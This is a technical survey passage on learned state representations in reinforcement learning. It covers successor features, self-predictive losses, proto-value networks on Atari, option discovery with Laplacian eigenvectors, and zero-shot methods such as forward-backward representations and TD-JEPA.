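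The fixed weights are a serious restriction. When the researchers also trained the weights in a four-room grid, a feature first resembled a smooth eigenvector but later turned into the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which changes sign between neighbouring cells. The theory also predicts that adding predictions for several policies or discounts has the same effect as one prediction for their average, unless the weights for each task start in separate subspaces.

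To test this at scale, the researchers added random cumulants to a Double DQN agent (a variant of DQN that overestimates values less) and compared it with agents that made other extra predictions. They used five Atari games and a version of Pong without negative rewards. The agent with random cumulants generally did well when rewards were rare, notably in Montezuma's Revenge. It also did better than expected in games with frequent rewards, although its learning was unstable in Seaquest. Every agent failed on three other games that were also modified to remove negative rewards, so the evidence on rare rewards comes from two games. Better scores also don't show that the features matched the theory, which the researchers examined only in small environments.

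### Networks that predict their own next features

A network can also predict its own features at the next step, without cumulants. Self-predictive learning minimises the squared difference between φ(s)B and φ(s′), where B is a small matrix learned along with the features. As with successor features, a constant output makes this error zero, yet the method often works in practice. Tang and colleagues explain why, assuming that B is always the best possible predictor for the current features and that the update treats φ(s′) as a constant.

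The errors of a least-squares fit are perpendicular to the vectors used for the fit, which here are the features. Each feature's update is a combination of these errors, so it is perpendicular to every feature. Such updates turn the features without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so features that start out different can't become the same. This holds exactly only for infinitely small steps. In simulations on 100 random environments, features collapsed when the researchers added noise to B or let the target change too. With ordinary step sizes, they collapsed partially but still captured information about P.

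If P is symmetric, all states count equally, and the features start perpendicular and of length 1, self-prediction training never lowers a score whose maximum is the sum of the d largest squared eigenvalues. Features that reach this maximum span the same space as the corresponding eigenvectors. Self-prediction therefore ranks eigenvectors by λ², while temporal-difference learning ranks them by λ. In the corridor, (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65) has eigenvalue 0.707 and (−0.27, 0.65, −0.65, 0.27) has −0.707. Self-prediction ranks them equally, but for γ = 0.9 the first contributes to value functions with a factor of 2.75 and the second with a factor of 0.61.

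Training can also fail to reach the maximum score. In a two-state example from Tang and colleagues, the agent switches states with probability 0.9, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. A single feature that starts near the eigenvector for −0.8 stays there, with a score of 0.64 instead of 1.

The symmetry assumption matters too. In the three-state chain, states 1 and 2 have the same successors, while states 2 and 3 have the same predecessors. The leading left singular vectors of P group states by shared successors, and the leading right singular vectors group them by shared predecessors. A single set of features has to serve as both input and target, and its score hardly improved in simulation. Tang and colleagues therefore train two sets of features, one to predict forwards and one to predict backwards, and prove that their joint score never falls if each column of P sums to 1. Both sets reached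 a high score on the chain. On 30 tasks in 3D environments, with three seeds, a deep version performed about as well overall as an agent that only predicted forwards. It scored up to 0.4 higher on some tasks, where 1 is human performance, and lower on others.

This theory assumes that the network predicts the next features without knowing the action, but in practice the predictor usually receives the action too. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, show that this changes how eigenvectors are ranked. An eigenvector's score is the square of its average eigenvalue across actions when the predictor doesn't receive the action, and the average of the squared eigenvalues when it does, which is larger by the variance of the eigenvalues across actions.

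In an environment with two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", the vector (1, −1) distinguishes the states. Its eigenvalue is 1 under "stay" and −1 under "switch", which average to 0 under a random policy. A predictor that does not receive the action therefore gives this feature a score of 0, even though it is the only feature that matters for choosing an action. A predictor that receives the action gives it the highest possible score, 1.

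The proof requires every action to have a symmetric transition matrix and all actions to share the same eigenvectors. Even the corridor violates this, because stepping right from state 2 leads to state 3, but stepping right from state 3 does not lead back. In 100 random environments built with symmetric matrices, features trained with and without the action predicted values about equally well. Those trained with the action had a clear advantage only in predicting how much better one action is than the policy's average, with a squared error of 0.61 against 0.76. When Khetarpal and colleagues added the two losses to deep agents, the one with the action did better on three of four grid-world tasks and two of three classic control tasks, and about equally well on the others.

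### Beyond a separate feature vector for every state

In a real network, an update for one image changes the features of many others. The Monte Carlo, temporal-difference and residual results all assume that this does not happen, as do the self-predictive proofs. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* leaves the case where it does to future work. The experiments with deep networks show that the extra predictions can help, but they do not show that the features converge to any particular subspace.

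*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that self-prediction is crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that it preserves information when the reward provides little. Random transitions may explain some of the harm. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) finds that common self-predictive losses are unbiased when transitions are deterministic but problematic when they are random. A squared-error loss teaches the network only the average of the possible next features, which is enough for a linear value function but doesn't describe the full range of outcomes.

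*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for an actual network with shared weights. The network has one hidden layer and is trained on samples from fixed-length episodes, with a separate copy for each step. In the paper's environments, rewards and transitions depend on quadratic functions of the observation that the network has to discover.

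They prove that a single temporal-difference update with an informative target aligns the hidden layer with the relevant quadratic function. This update also predicts better than one that changes only the output weights, and its response to that function is 2(d + 1) times as large, where d is now the number of inputs. The targets don't have to be accurate. A half-trained estimate for a later step is enough for the network to start learning useful features at an earlier step with no reward of its own.

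The proof applies to environments that Li and colleagues constructed for the purpose. In these, the probability of any next observation is within 50% of its value under a uniform draw, so the state has little influence on what follows. In the corridor, by contrast, each state has two possible successors, and the value function depends on which states are close together. The theorem also covers the prediction of only one reward, so it doesn't establish that a network trained on many cumulants finds the singular vectors or the invariant subspace that the tabular theory predicts.

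## How well do these features work as pre-training for Atari games?

The theory in the last section applies to tables of states, and it leaves open how much the features help when an agent sees only images. Atari 2600 games are the usual test. *Proto-Value Networks* trained a network to predict discounted sums from recorded play, without using the score. It then froze the network's weights, so the agent had to learn each game from fixed features.

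### Predicting visits to random sets of screens

An Atari screen rarely repeats exactly, so the network predicts visits to sets of screens, as in the successor measure. The researchers draw m sets S₁, …, S_m at random before training and keep them fixed. Each set acts as an invented reward, with r_i(x) = 1 if screen x is in S_i and 0 otherwise. For each set and each action, the network outputs a number ψ_i(x, a). Its correct value is the expected discounted number of visits to S_i if the agent takes action a at screen x and then acts uniformly at random. For a recorded step from x to x′ with action a, the loss is

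(r_i(x) + γ · average of ψ_i(x′, a′) over all actions a′ − ψ_i(x, a))²,

averaged over the sets. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and these outputs are the features. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and the set {4}, the correct predictions in state 1 are 0.9 × 1.87 = 1.68 for stepping right and 0.9 × 1.53 = 1.38 for stepping left. They average 1.53, the entry M(1, 4) of the random walk's successor representation.

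Averaging over a′ makes the correct predictions independent of how the recorded agent behaved. The next screen x′ depends only on x, a and the game, and the loss never uses the agent's next recorded action. The learned features still depend on the agent's behavior, because the logs determine which screens the network trains on, and a network of limited size fits frequent screens best. The logs came from DQN agents that were learning to raise their scores, so the real reward influenced the features indirectly.

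The researchers also tried replacing the average with the highest ψ_i(x′, a′), so that the network learns the value of the best policy for reaching each set. In the corridor, the best policy for the set {4} is to step right every time. Each set now has its own policy, and the values of separate sets no longer add up to the value of the combined set. Under the random policy, the value of {1, 4} in state 1 is the sum of the values of {1} and {4}, 3.97 + 1.53 = 5.50. Under the best policies, the separate values are 10 and 7.29, but the value of {1, 4} is 10, because the agent can't be at both ends at once.

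On Atari, the version with the average had a much higher median score than the version with the maximum. The researchers suggest two reasons. Taking the maximum of noisy predictions favours overestimates, and the logs may contain too little of what the best policies would do. The random policy also differs from the logged behaviour, but they expect this mismatch to have a milder effect.

### How the sets get their size

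A separate network with fixed random weights defines each set. The network turns a screen x into one number g(x), and x belongs to the set if g(x) + b is at least 0. Without the adjustable number b, a random network might accept nearly every screen or almost none, so the researchers tune b by quantile regression until the set contains a chosen fraction p of screens. Each time a screen passes, b falls by 1 − p times a small step, and each time a screen fails, b rises by p times that step. These changes balance when a fraction p of the screens passes. The researchers chose p to match how often real Atari games give rewards. Sets defined by networks worked much better than sets defined by hashing the pixels.

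*Proto-Value Networks* proves that, with a table of states and a symmetric P, a network that predicts visits to every set of k states learns the same features for any k from 1 to n − 1, where n is the number of states. Let G be the matrix with one column per set, as in the last section. Each diagonal entry of GGᵀ counts the sets that contain a given state, and each other entry counts the sets that contain a given pair of states. Because every set of k states is included, all the diagonal entries are equal, and so are all the others. In the corridor with k = 2, they are 3 and 1. GGᵀ therefore multiplies the constant vector by one number and every vector perpendicular to it by another, so the eigenvectors of M are also eigenvectors of MGGᵀMᵀ, the matrix that determines the features. The proof requires all sets of k states, whereas the Atari network trained on at most 100 sets.

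### Frozen features on 46 games

The main experiment covered the 46 games in RL Unplugged, a public collection of logged play. The researchers pre-trained a separate network for each game, using 100 sets and a standard convolutional network, Impala-CNN, made eight times wider. They then froze each network and trained a single linear layer on top with DQN's learning rule for 3.75 million agent steps. An agent step is one choice of action, lasting four frames. DQN usually trains for 50 million steps, so the frozen-feature agent trained on the real reward for 7.5% as many steps, but it had also learned from a large amount of recorded play, which DQN had not.

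Four other kinds of frozen features went through the same test, with networks of the same size:

- an untrained network with random weights;
- random cumulants, where the invented reward is the change in a random function from one screen to the next and the learning target uses the maximum over actions;
- self-predictive representations, from a network that predicts its own future features;
- behaviour cloning, where the network predicts the action that the recorded agent took.

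Proto-value networks beat all four on every aggregate measure of score. The per-game scores show how consistent this lead was over the three trained rivals, and how the features compare with those of agents that used the real reward throughout:

| compared with | games (of 46) where proto-value networks scored higher |
|---|---|
| behaviour cloning, frozen | 39 |
| self-predictive representations, frozen | 36 |
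| random cumulants, frozen | 34 |
| DQN after 50 million steps | 13 |
| features pre-trained on the real reward, frozen | 7 |

The per-game scores come from one pre-training run and three runs of the linear layer per game, so narrow wins are weak evidence. Proto-value networks beat all of the first three competing methods in 25 games.

The features in the last row were pre-trained on the real reward. With the same linear layer and the same 3.75 million steps, they beat DQN in 35 games. A linear layer can therefore play well after short training if the features suit the game, and in most games the reward-free features did not suit it well enough. They did very well in a few games, scoring 78,671 in Demon Attack against 4,428 for DQN, and 15,401 in Asterix against 2,953.

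In Breakout, these features scored 16, against 96 for DQN and 334 for random cumulants. A random player soon misses the ball in Breakout, so the states it goes on to visit may contain little information about skilled play. Random cumulants also did better in Crazy Climber, with 133,041 against 19,259, so the advantage of predicting a random policy does not hold in every game.

### Why are so few predictions enough?

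To see how many sets a network can use, the researchers trained Impala networks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the standard width on 0 to 100 sets, in steps of 10. They measured performance after a million agent steps on five games, with three pre-training runs per game and three runs of the linear layer for each. Wider networks did better. The network of twice the standard width did best with 10 sets, and the one of eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100.

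The tabular theory does not predict such small numbers of sets. Ten sets in a game with six actions give the network 60 quantities to predict. In the tabular case, these can determine at most 60 directions in feature space, and the other features would be arbitrary. Under the bound in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, there should also be more cumulants than features, but here the smaller networks got worse as the number of sets grew.

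*Proto-Value Networks* hypothesizes that a single prediction produces much richer features than expected. This is plausible because a real network computes all its predictions with the same layers, which the tabular theory leaves out. To predict how often a random player will reach even one set of screens, these layers may have to detect moving objects and their directions, which would be useful for other predictions too.

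Wider networks may also do better partly because they have more features, even random ones. But networks of every width improved markedly when the number of sets rose from 0, so the predictions must have helped too. The researchers could not explain why more sets made the smaller networks worse. Competition for limited capacity would fit the pattern, but even the widest network, with tens of millions of weights, supported only about 100 sets.

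### Later tests of frozen features

In *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested frozen features in a harder setting, with 100,000 agent steps in each of 26 games. They pre-trained on 1.5 million frames from the logs of a weak, partly trained agent. Their method, SimTPR, trains a network to predict its own later features and penalizes correlation between features to prevent collapse. They then froze this network and trained a two-layer network on top of it with Rainbow, a stronger successor of DQN.

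Each method's score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. An agent without pre-training scored 0.161. Three methods that learned from single images scored between 0.224 and 0.266, and three that predicted later states, including SimTPR, scored 0.302, 0.353 and 0.451. Behaviour cloning, which also needs the recorded actions, scored 0.413. The ranking suggests that learning from the order of screens helps, though the methods differ in other ways too.

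Lee and colleagues also measured the rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, out of a possible 512. Without protection against collapse, the rank was 156 and the score 0.189. The penalty raised the rank to 421 and the score to 0.451. A contrastive loss, which pushes apart the features of different screens, gave a rank of 443 but a score of only 0.331. A high rank therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, although every game with a rank of 300 or less had a low score.

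Freezing a pre-trained network is a useful test of its features, but it does not always give the best agent. Lee and colleagues' agent scored 0.451 with the network frozen and 0.366 when the network kept learning. When they also reset the layers on top every 40,000 updates, the score rose to 0.601.

More recent work has tested features from an untrained network with longer training. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) reports that five agents with frozen random convolutional layers and trainable later layers finished between +16 and +20 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. They needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero. In Breakout, three agents of this kind scored 221, 303 and 351, against 388 for one with trained convolutional layers. This was without sticky actions, where the game sometimes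 repeats the previous action instead of the new one. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Breakout agents with frozen random layers did not learn when the chance of repetition was fixed at 25%.

Norton attributes part of the slow learning in Pong to where the features lie rather than what information they contain. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the features of all screens form a tight cluster far from zero. The distance from zero to the cluster's centre was typically about 27 times the cluster's spread. Units in the next layer output zero when their weighted input is negative. With such a cluster, many units have negative input for every screen and so receive no training signal. At the end of training, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units were still active.

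Subtracting the average screen from every input raised the number of working units to between 59 and 63. The agents then reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained convolutional layers on ordinary screens. Without the subtraction, none reached 18 in 50 million steps. In Breakout, the subtraction kept more units working, but the agents still did much worse than the trained network.

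Most of these comparisons rest on a single run per network and setting, in three games. They are still a reason to centre the inputs before concluding that random features lack information. *Proto-Value Networks* tested random features with a linear layer, which has no units that can switch off, so Norton's explanation does not directly account for their poor results there.

### Features as goals for exploration

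All these agents used the features as inputs, so the layers on top had to compute every value from them. An agent can also use a feature as a goal, by rewarding itself for increasing or decreasing it. In the corridor, an agent rewarded for increasing the second eigenvector, (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65), receives 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38 for the three steps from state 1 to state 4. A policy that maximises this reward takes 3 steps, whereas a random walk needs 12 on average. A feature used as a goal only has to lead the agent somewhere useful, whereas an input has to help fit the value function accurately.

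Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an Atari agent called Wayfarer on this idea. Wayfarer has no pre-training phase. It trains three networks at the same time, each with its own convolutional layers, as it plays:

1. The representation network learns six Laplacian eigenvectors with the loss of Gomez and colleagues. It applies the loss to pairs of screens one or more steps apart.
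2. The skill network learns two options for each of the five non-constant eigenvectors, one rewarded for increasing the eigenvector and one for decreasing it.
3. The main network learns from the game's score to choose among the 18 joystick actions and the 10 options. An option runs for five steps on average before the main network chooses again.

The smoothest eigenvectors of a game may describe things that the agent can't affect. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road by moving up or down, the smoothest non-constant eigenvector at first tracked the two slowest cars. An option that follows it would be rewarded for the cars' movement. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train the representation network to predict the action the agent took at the first of two screens several steps apart. This favours features that depend on the agent's actions, and with this training the eigenvector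 tracked the player's height on the screen.

The Wayfarer experiments used ten games that are hard because rewards are rare or long delayed. They used sticky actions, with five runs per game and 50 million agent steps. The table shows average scores over the last 10% of training for six of the games. Like Wayfarer, Rainbow and IQN learn without a model, from one copy of the game at a time. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and collects data from several copies at once.

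| game | human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |

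Across all ten games, Wayfarer's interquartile mean was 0.65 on the human scale, ahead of Rainbow and IQN and about level with DreamerV3. Its gains came in games that require long exploration. In Private Eye, within the first 6% of training, one option had learned to lead the player to a gun that takes about 600 correct joystick actions to reach. But in Skiing, Wayfarer did worse than random play, which scores −17,098. Rainbow and IQN played under easier conditions, including no sticky actions, so the comparison may understate Wayfarer's lead over them.

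To measure the effect of the options, Lintunen and Machado removed them and trained for half as long, with three runs per game. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of the agent without options, and its interquartile mean was 1.44 times as high. Using the options only for random exploration, without learning when to choose them, worked about as well as the full agent in the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall. So the features helped the agent partly by helping it reach new places and partly by giving its main network longer actions to choose from.

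The two uses of the features also fail differently. A linear layer on top of a frozen network cannot recover information the network leaves out. Wayfarer's main network learns its own features from the screen, so with a poor eigenvector it wastes time on useless options, which it can learn to avoid. But Wayfarer needs far more play with the real reward, 50 million steps compared with 3.75 million for the linear layer.

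No experiment has compared the two uses under equal conditions. Only Pong, Freeway and Beam Rider appear in both the set of 46 games and the set of ten hard ones. Proto-value networks scored 20.1 in Pong, 18.9 in Freeway and 8,646 in Beam Rider, while Wayfarer scored 20.1, 33.7 and 5,077 in the same games.

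## Which features work best when the reward is revealed only after training?

The agents in the last section needed at least 100,000 steps of play with the real reward before they could make good use of their features. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent gets no such steps. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes an agent that first trains on a fixed collection of recorded transitions without rewards. It is then given a reward, either as a formula or as a sample of states with their rewards, and must immediately produce a good policy using only elementary computations, with no further learning or planning.

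### Universal successor features

Generalized policy improvement can only recombine the policies that the agent happened to store. Universal successor features cover a whole family of policies in one network, with one policy for every reward in the span of the base features:

1. The agent learns base features φ(s) by any method that needs no rewards.
2. It trains a network ψ(s, a, z) whose extra input z is a vector of reward weights. The policy π_z takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z, and ψ(s, a, z) learns the successor features of that policy. Training covers many random values of z.
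3. When a reward r arrives, the agent finds its weights by linear regression on the recorded states, z_r = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr], and follows the policy for z_r.

If r is exactly a weighted sum of the base features and step 2 has succeeded, this policy is optimal. Otherwise the agent acts on the projected reward, which is the closest reward that the features can represent. Suppose the base features for the corridor are its two smoothest eigenvectors. For a reward in state 4, the regression gives (−0.18, 0.07, 0.43, 0.68), and the agent correctly walks right. For a reward in state 2, it gives (0.43, 0.32, 0.18, 0.07), so the agent walks past state 2 and stays at the left wall. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) justifies acting on the projected reward by showing that, for given features, the policies that minimise its measure of zero-shot loss are the optimal policies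 for the projected rewards.

In step 2, the agent needs only the number ψ · z to choose actions. Touati and colleagues therefore minimise

(ψ(s, a, z) · z − φ(s′) · z − γψ(s′, π_z(s′), z) · z)²,

which is ordinary action-value learning for the reward φ · z. They found that this worked better than fitting the whole vector ψ. Half of their random weights z came from a uniform draw on a sphere, and the other half were the weights for reaching a randomly chosen recorded state.

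A few features can be enough for many goals. On a ring of n states where the agent steps left or right, Touati and colleagues use just cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n), the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the ring's Laplacian. For a goal g, the regression gives a reward proportional to cos(2π(s − g)/n), which is highest at g and falls evenly on both sides, so the agent takes the shorter way round. In a maze, the coordinates x and y describe the agent's position completely but make poor base features, because a reward of the form ax + by is always highest at an edge and can't direct the agent to a goal in the middle of a room.

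### Learning both halves at once

Forward-backward representations remove the choice of base features by approximating the successor measure itself. A forward network F and a backward network B learn to satisfy

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′),

where M counts the discounted visits to s′ under the policy π_z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the recorded data in state s′. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes B(s′) as a summary of the possible routes to s′. The policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

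The weights for a new reward are now an average, z_r = E[r(s)B(s)], with no matrix to invert. This follows from multiplying the approximation by r(s′) and summing over s′. The left side becomes the action value of π_z for the reward r, and the right side becomes F(s, a, z) · z_r. If the agent sets z = z_r, π_z always takes the action with the highest value under π_z itself. No single change of action can improve such a policy, so it is optimal. The argument works for any reward, but only if the approximation is exact. With d features, exact optimality holds only for rewards in the span of B, the same limit as for successor features.

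Training uses the recursion for the successor measure, M = P + γPM. For a recorded step from s to s⁺ and an independently drawn state x, the loss is

E[(F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γF̄(s⁺, π_z(s⁺), z) · B̄(x))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)].

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which the update treats as constants. The first term pulls the predicted visits to x towards γ times the visits predicted from the next state. The second term raises the prediction for the state that the agent entered. Doubling F and halving B leaves the predictions unchanged, so a penalty keeps E[BBᵀ] close to the identity matrix.

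Unlike the joint loss for φ and ψ, this loss doesn't allow F and B to collapse to zero, because they would then predict no visits to any state. After successful training, F contains the successor features of the base features E[BBᵀ]⁻¹B, so the method learns both from a single loss.

### The first broad comparison

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with successor features built on ten kinds of base features. The 13 tasks involved controlling a point in a four-room maze or a simulated two-legged walker, cheetah or four-legged robot. Three exploration algorithms each collected a dataset in every environment. Each method used ten random seeds and 50 features (100 in the maze) per dataset. Outside the maze, the methods identified each task from 10,000 reward samples. The reference was TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, trained on the same data with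 the task's rewards included.

Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of TD3's score and Laplacian eigenvectors came second with 74%. The other features worked in some environments and failed in others, as these scores for one of the three datasets show:

| features | maze goals | walker, walk | cheetah, walk | quadruped, walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward-backward | 710 | 760 | 827 | 528 |
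| Laplacian eigenvectors | 707 | 748 | 330 | 410 |
| factors of M for the recorded behaviour | 532 | 853 | 446 | 516 |
| factors of P | 759 | 818 | 29 | 310 |
| contrastive learning | 736 | 53 | 622 | 210 |
| predicting the next state's features | 8 | 30 | 567 | 527 |
| autoencoder (reconstructs the state) | 4 | 457 | 337 | 486 |
| untrained network | 9 | 152 | 289 | 586 |

The two leading methods had uneven results. The untrained network beat both on the quadruped. The Laplacian's weak result on the cheetah was specific to this dataset; on another dataset, it scored 900 on the same task, against 844 for forward-backward representations.

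The methods differed most in the maze. Networks that reconstruct the state or predict the next one can do so from the coordinates alone, so training does not push them to learn anything else. For these methods and for the untrained network, the features varied noticeably along 15% to 38% of the possible directions in feature space, compared with 100% for the methods that worked. The results are weaker evidence about other bodies and random transitions, because Touati and colleagues chose most of the settings by hand on the walker and all the environments were deterministic.

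They also explain why factoring M can work better than factoring P. When a single action changes little, P is close to the identity matrix and its leading eigenvalues are nearly equal. For a random walk on a ring of 100 states, the three largest distinct eigenvalues below 1 are 0.998, 0.992 and 0.982. The corresponding eigenvalues of M approach 507, 127 and 56 as γ approaches 1, so a few features capture much more of M than of P. The Laplacian is a partial exception. It uses single steps, but it approximates I − P, which is small when P is close to the identity.

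### Which features are best in theory?

The 2023 comparison could rank only the features it included. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the best features for an agent that stays close to a reference policy π₀, usually the one that collected the data. The agent's return is reduced by T times the divergence of its action probabilities from those of π₀, with T large. To a good approximation, the best such policy multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value under π₀. An agent with successor features does the same with an estimate of that value, Q̂, which is exact only for the projected reward.

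Ollivier proves that the loss from an imperfect estimate is, up to terms of order 1/T²,

1/(2T(1 − γ)) × the average squared error in the advantage,

where the advantage is how much better an action is than π₀'s average in the same state. An estimate that is too high by the same amount for every action in a state costs nothing. This gives each feature a score: use the feature itself as the reward and compute the average squared advantage under π₀. For d perpendicular features of equal size, the expected gain is proportional to the sum of their scores. The best features are therefore the rewards for which the choice of action matters most.

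The rewards themselves are random, and the result holds for three kinds:

- dense noise, with an independent random value for every state-action pair;
- a single goal, drawn at random from the data;
- a random number of scattered rewards with random sizes and signs.

These different tasks favour the same features because the expected gain depends on the reward only through squares and products of its values. On average, these are the same for random goals as for noise. Scattered rewards add a term that corresponds to a constant reward, which doesn't change the best features because it makes no action better than any other.

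The features have a simple form when transitions are deterministic and γ approaches 1. Let Δ = I − P, where P now describes moves between state-action pairs under π₀, and let an asterisk mark the same matrix for the process run backwards in time. The best features are the eigenvectors of

Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*

with the largest eigenvalues, whereas Laplacian features are the eigenvectors of Δ + Δ* with the smallest. If the process looks the same in both directions, the two sets coincide, because inverting Δ turns its smallest eigenvalues into the largest. Otherwise, it matters whether one inverts before or after adding the two directions. A moving body is never reversible in this sense, since undoing a step would require its speed to change sign instantly.

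The two rankings can differ widely. In one small example, an agent on a ring of nine cells steps left, stays put or steps right at random, while a clock with 12 positions advances by one at every step. The smoothest non-constant functions of the clock have a Laplacian eigenvalue of 0.134, compared with 0.156 for those of the agent's position. An agent that keeps two non-constant Laplacian features therefore keeps two functions of the clock and none of its position. Under Ollivier's criterion, the clock functions score 0 because no action affects the clock, while the position functions score about 12. Similarly, the smoothest eigenvector in Freeway at first tracked the cars.

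For γ near 1, the best features describe large-scale variation, as proto-value functions do. For γ near 0, only the immediate reward matters, and the best features differ most between actions in the same state. For deterministic transitions and any γ between these extremes, the matrix is Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* − (1 − γ²)(Δ⁻¹)*Δ⁻¹, with Δ = I − γP.

The theory also rules out using average Bellman error to choose between feature sets of the same size. Successor features solve Bellman's equation exactly for the projected reward, so the Bellman error for the true reward is the part of the reward that the projection leaves out. Averaged over random rewards, its squared size is the number of state-action pairs minus d for any d independent features.

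Ollivier suggests that forward-backward and Laplacian features did well in 2023 because they came closest to the optimal ones. This is plausible but untested, since the paper gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features. The result may not apply to an agent whose best policy is far from π₀, because the proof needs a large T. It also doesn't cover changes in the dynamics.

### Successor features in a learned space

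Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, return to learning base features and successor features together. Their agent has two encoders. A state encoder h produces the input for choosing actions, and a task encoder φ produces the base features for the reward regression. A predictor T learns to minimise

‖T(h(s), a, z) − φ(s′) − γT(h(s′), a′, z)‖²,

where a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′. This is the error that led to collapse earlier, with two differences. The update treats everything after the first term as a constant, and a penalty keeps the features perpendicular. T learns the successor features of φ, so the agent can use it to train its policies. A mirrored loss trains φ by predicting the future values of h.

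Bagatella and colleagues prove that features trained with this loss don't collapse, extending the proof for self-predictive features under the same idealised assumptions. They also prove that the loss produces the same updates as a direct approximation of the successor measure. The main version of this proof assumes symmetric transition matrices, which real control tasks don't have.

Their experiments covered 65 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (the same kinds of bodies as in the 2023 comparison) and OGBench. They gave every method the same architecture and a comparable search over settings. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 for the control tasks and success rates in per cent for OGBench:

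| method | control, images | control, body states | OGBench, images | OGBench, body states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenvectors | 293 | 591 | 30.6 | 14.8 |
| forward-backward | 456 | 648 | 39.9 | 39.0 |
| regularized latent dynamics prediction | 526 | 610 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| one step ahead, recorded behaviour | 514 | 619 | 40.3 | 26.4 |
| many steps ahead, recorded behaviour | 582 | 645 | 41.6 | 30.4 |
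| TD-JEPA | 629 | 661 | 41.3 | 38.0 |

Laplacian eigenvectors, which ranked second in a 2023 comparison, came last of eight methods in three of the four sets of results. TD-JEPA had its clearest lead on control tasks with images as input. With body states as input, it was only slightly ahead of forward-backward representations on control tasks and slightly behind them on OGBench.

### Is it necessary to predict successors at all?

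*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* argues that a simpler loss is enough to learn the base features. The network learns to predict features one or five steps ahead, using targets from a slowly updated copy of itself, and a penalty pushes the features of different states to be perpendicular. All feature vectors have the same length. Without the penalty, the features of different states grew more alike during training, and the average return fell.

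Successor prediction can introduce errors into the features when actions are missing from the data. The forward-backward loss evaluates F at the action that π_z would take in the next state. If the data don't include that action, the network must extrapolate its consequences, and the error passes into the features. Predicting the next features avoids this problem because it uses only recorded actions. The paper proves that the resulting policy approaches the optimal one as the prediction loss and the errors in choosing actions vanish, provided that rewards and action values are linear in the features and the data cover the relevant actions.

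The experiments on narrow data support this argument. On six datasets of simulated running and hopping, with ten seeds, the simpler method had an average normalised return of 74, compared with 49 for forward-backward representations and 64 for HILP, which learns features whose distances estimate how many steps separate two states. On the walker dataset that included expert behaviour, adding the forward-backward loss to the simpler method reduced its return from 101 to 27, though the same change made no difference on the half-cheetah. Each dataset came with only one reward, so these tests measure performance on narrow data better than they measure adaptation to many tasks.

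The maze results are more surprising evidence in its favour. In 2023, predicting the next state's features failed completely on the mazes, and Touati and colleagues doubted that a penalty would solve the problem, because the network could keep the coordinates and add irrelevant features. But with the penalty, vectors of equal length and 512 features, this simpler method averaged 671 over four maze goals, against 610 for forward-backward representations.

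Other results favour predicting further ahead. In the table above, predicting many steps instead of one improved every column, and predicting the future under the agent's own policies instead of the recorded behaviour improved three of the four. OGBench's datasets also have low coverage, yet with body states as input, forward-backward representations succeeded in 39.0% of attempts, against 27.1% for regularized latent dynamics prediction. The difference was largest where the agent had to assemble a route from pieces. In a medium maze with data from noisy exploration, an ant-like robot succeeded in 52% of attempts with forward-backward representations and 5% with the simpler method. When the data contained long, purposeful trips through the same maze, the two methods were about equal, at 73% and 75%.

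This pattern suggests that successor prediction matters most when good behaviour differs greatly from the recorded behaviour. The simpler method still uses some successor prediction. After freezing the features, it trains ψ and the policies with the forward-backward loss, keeping B fixed. Replacing this loss with the usual loss for successor features, on the same frozen features, lowered the average quadruped score from 613 to 270.

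These differences in training make it hard to rank the features themselves. Laplacian eigenvectors averaged 137 on the walker's tasks in the paper on regularized latent dynamics prediction, 613 in the 2023 comparison on data from the same exploration algorithm, and 770 in the experiments of Bagatella and colleagues. These gaps are larger than most of the gaps between different kinds of features within any single study.

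## When do a few spectral features fail to represent the value function?

An agent that keeps only a few eigenvectors loses any part of the value function that lies along the others. This loss, called the truncation error, can make its value predictions poor even when the eigenvectors are exact.

### Rewards that smooth features miss

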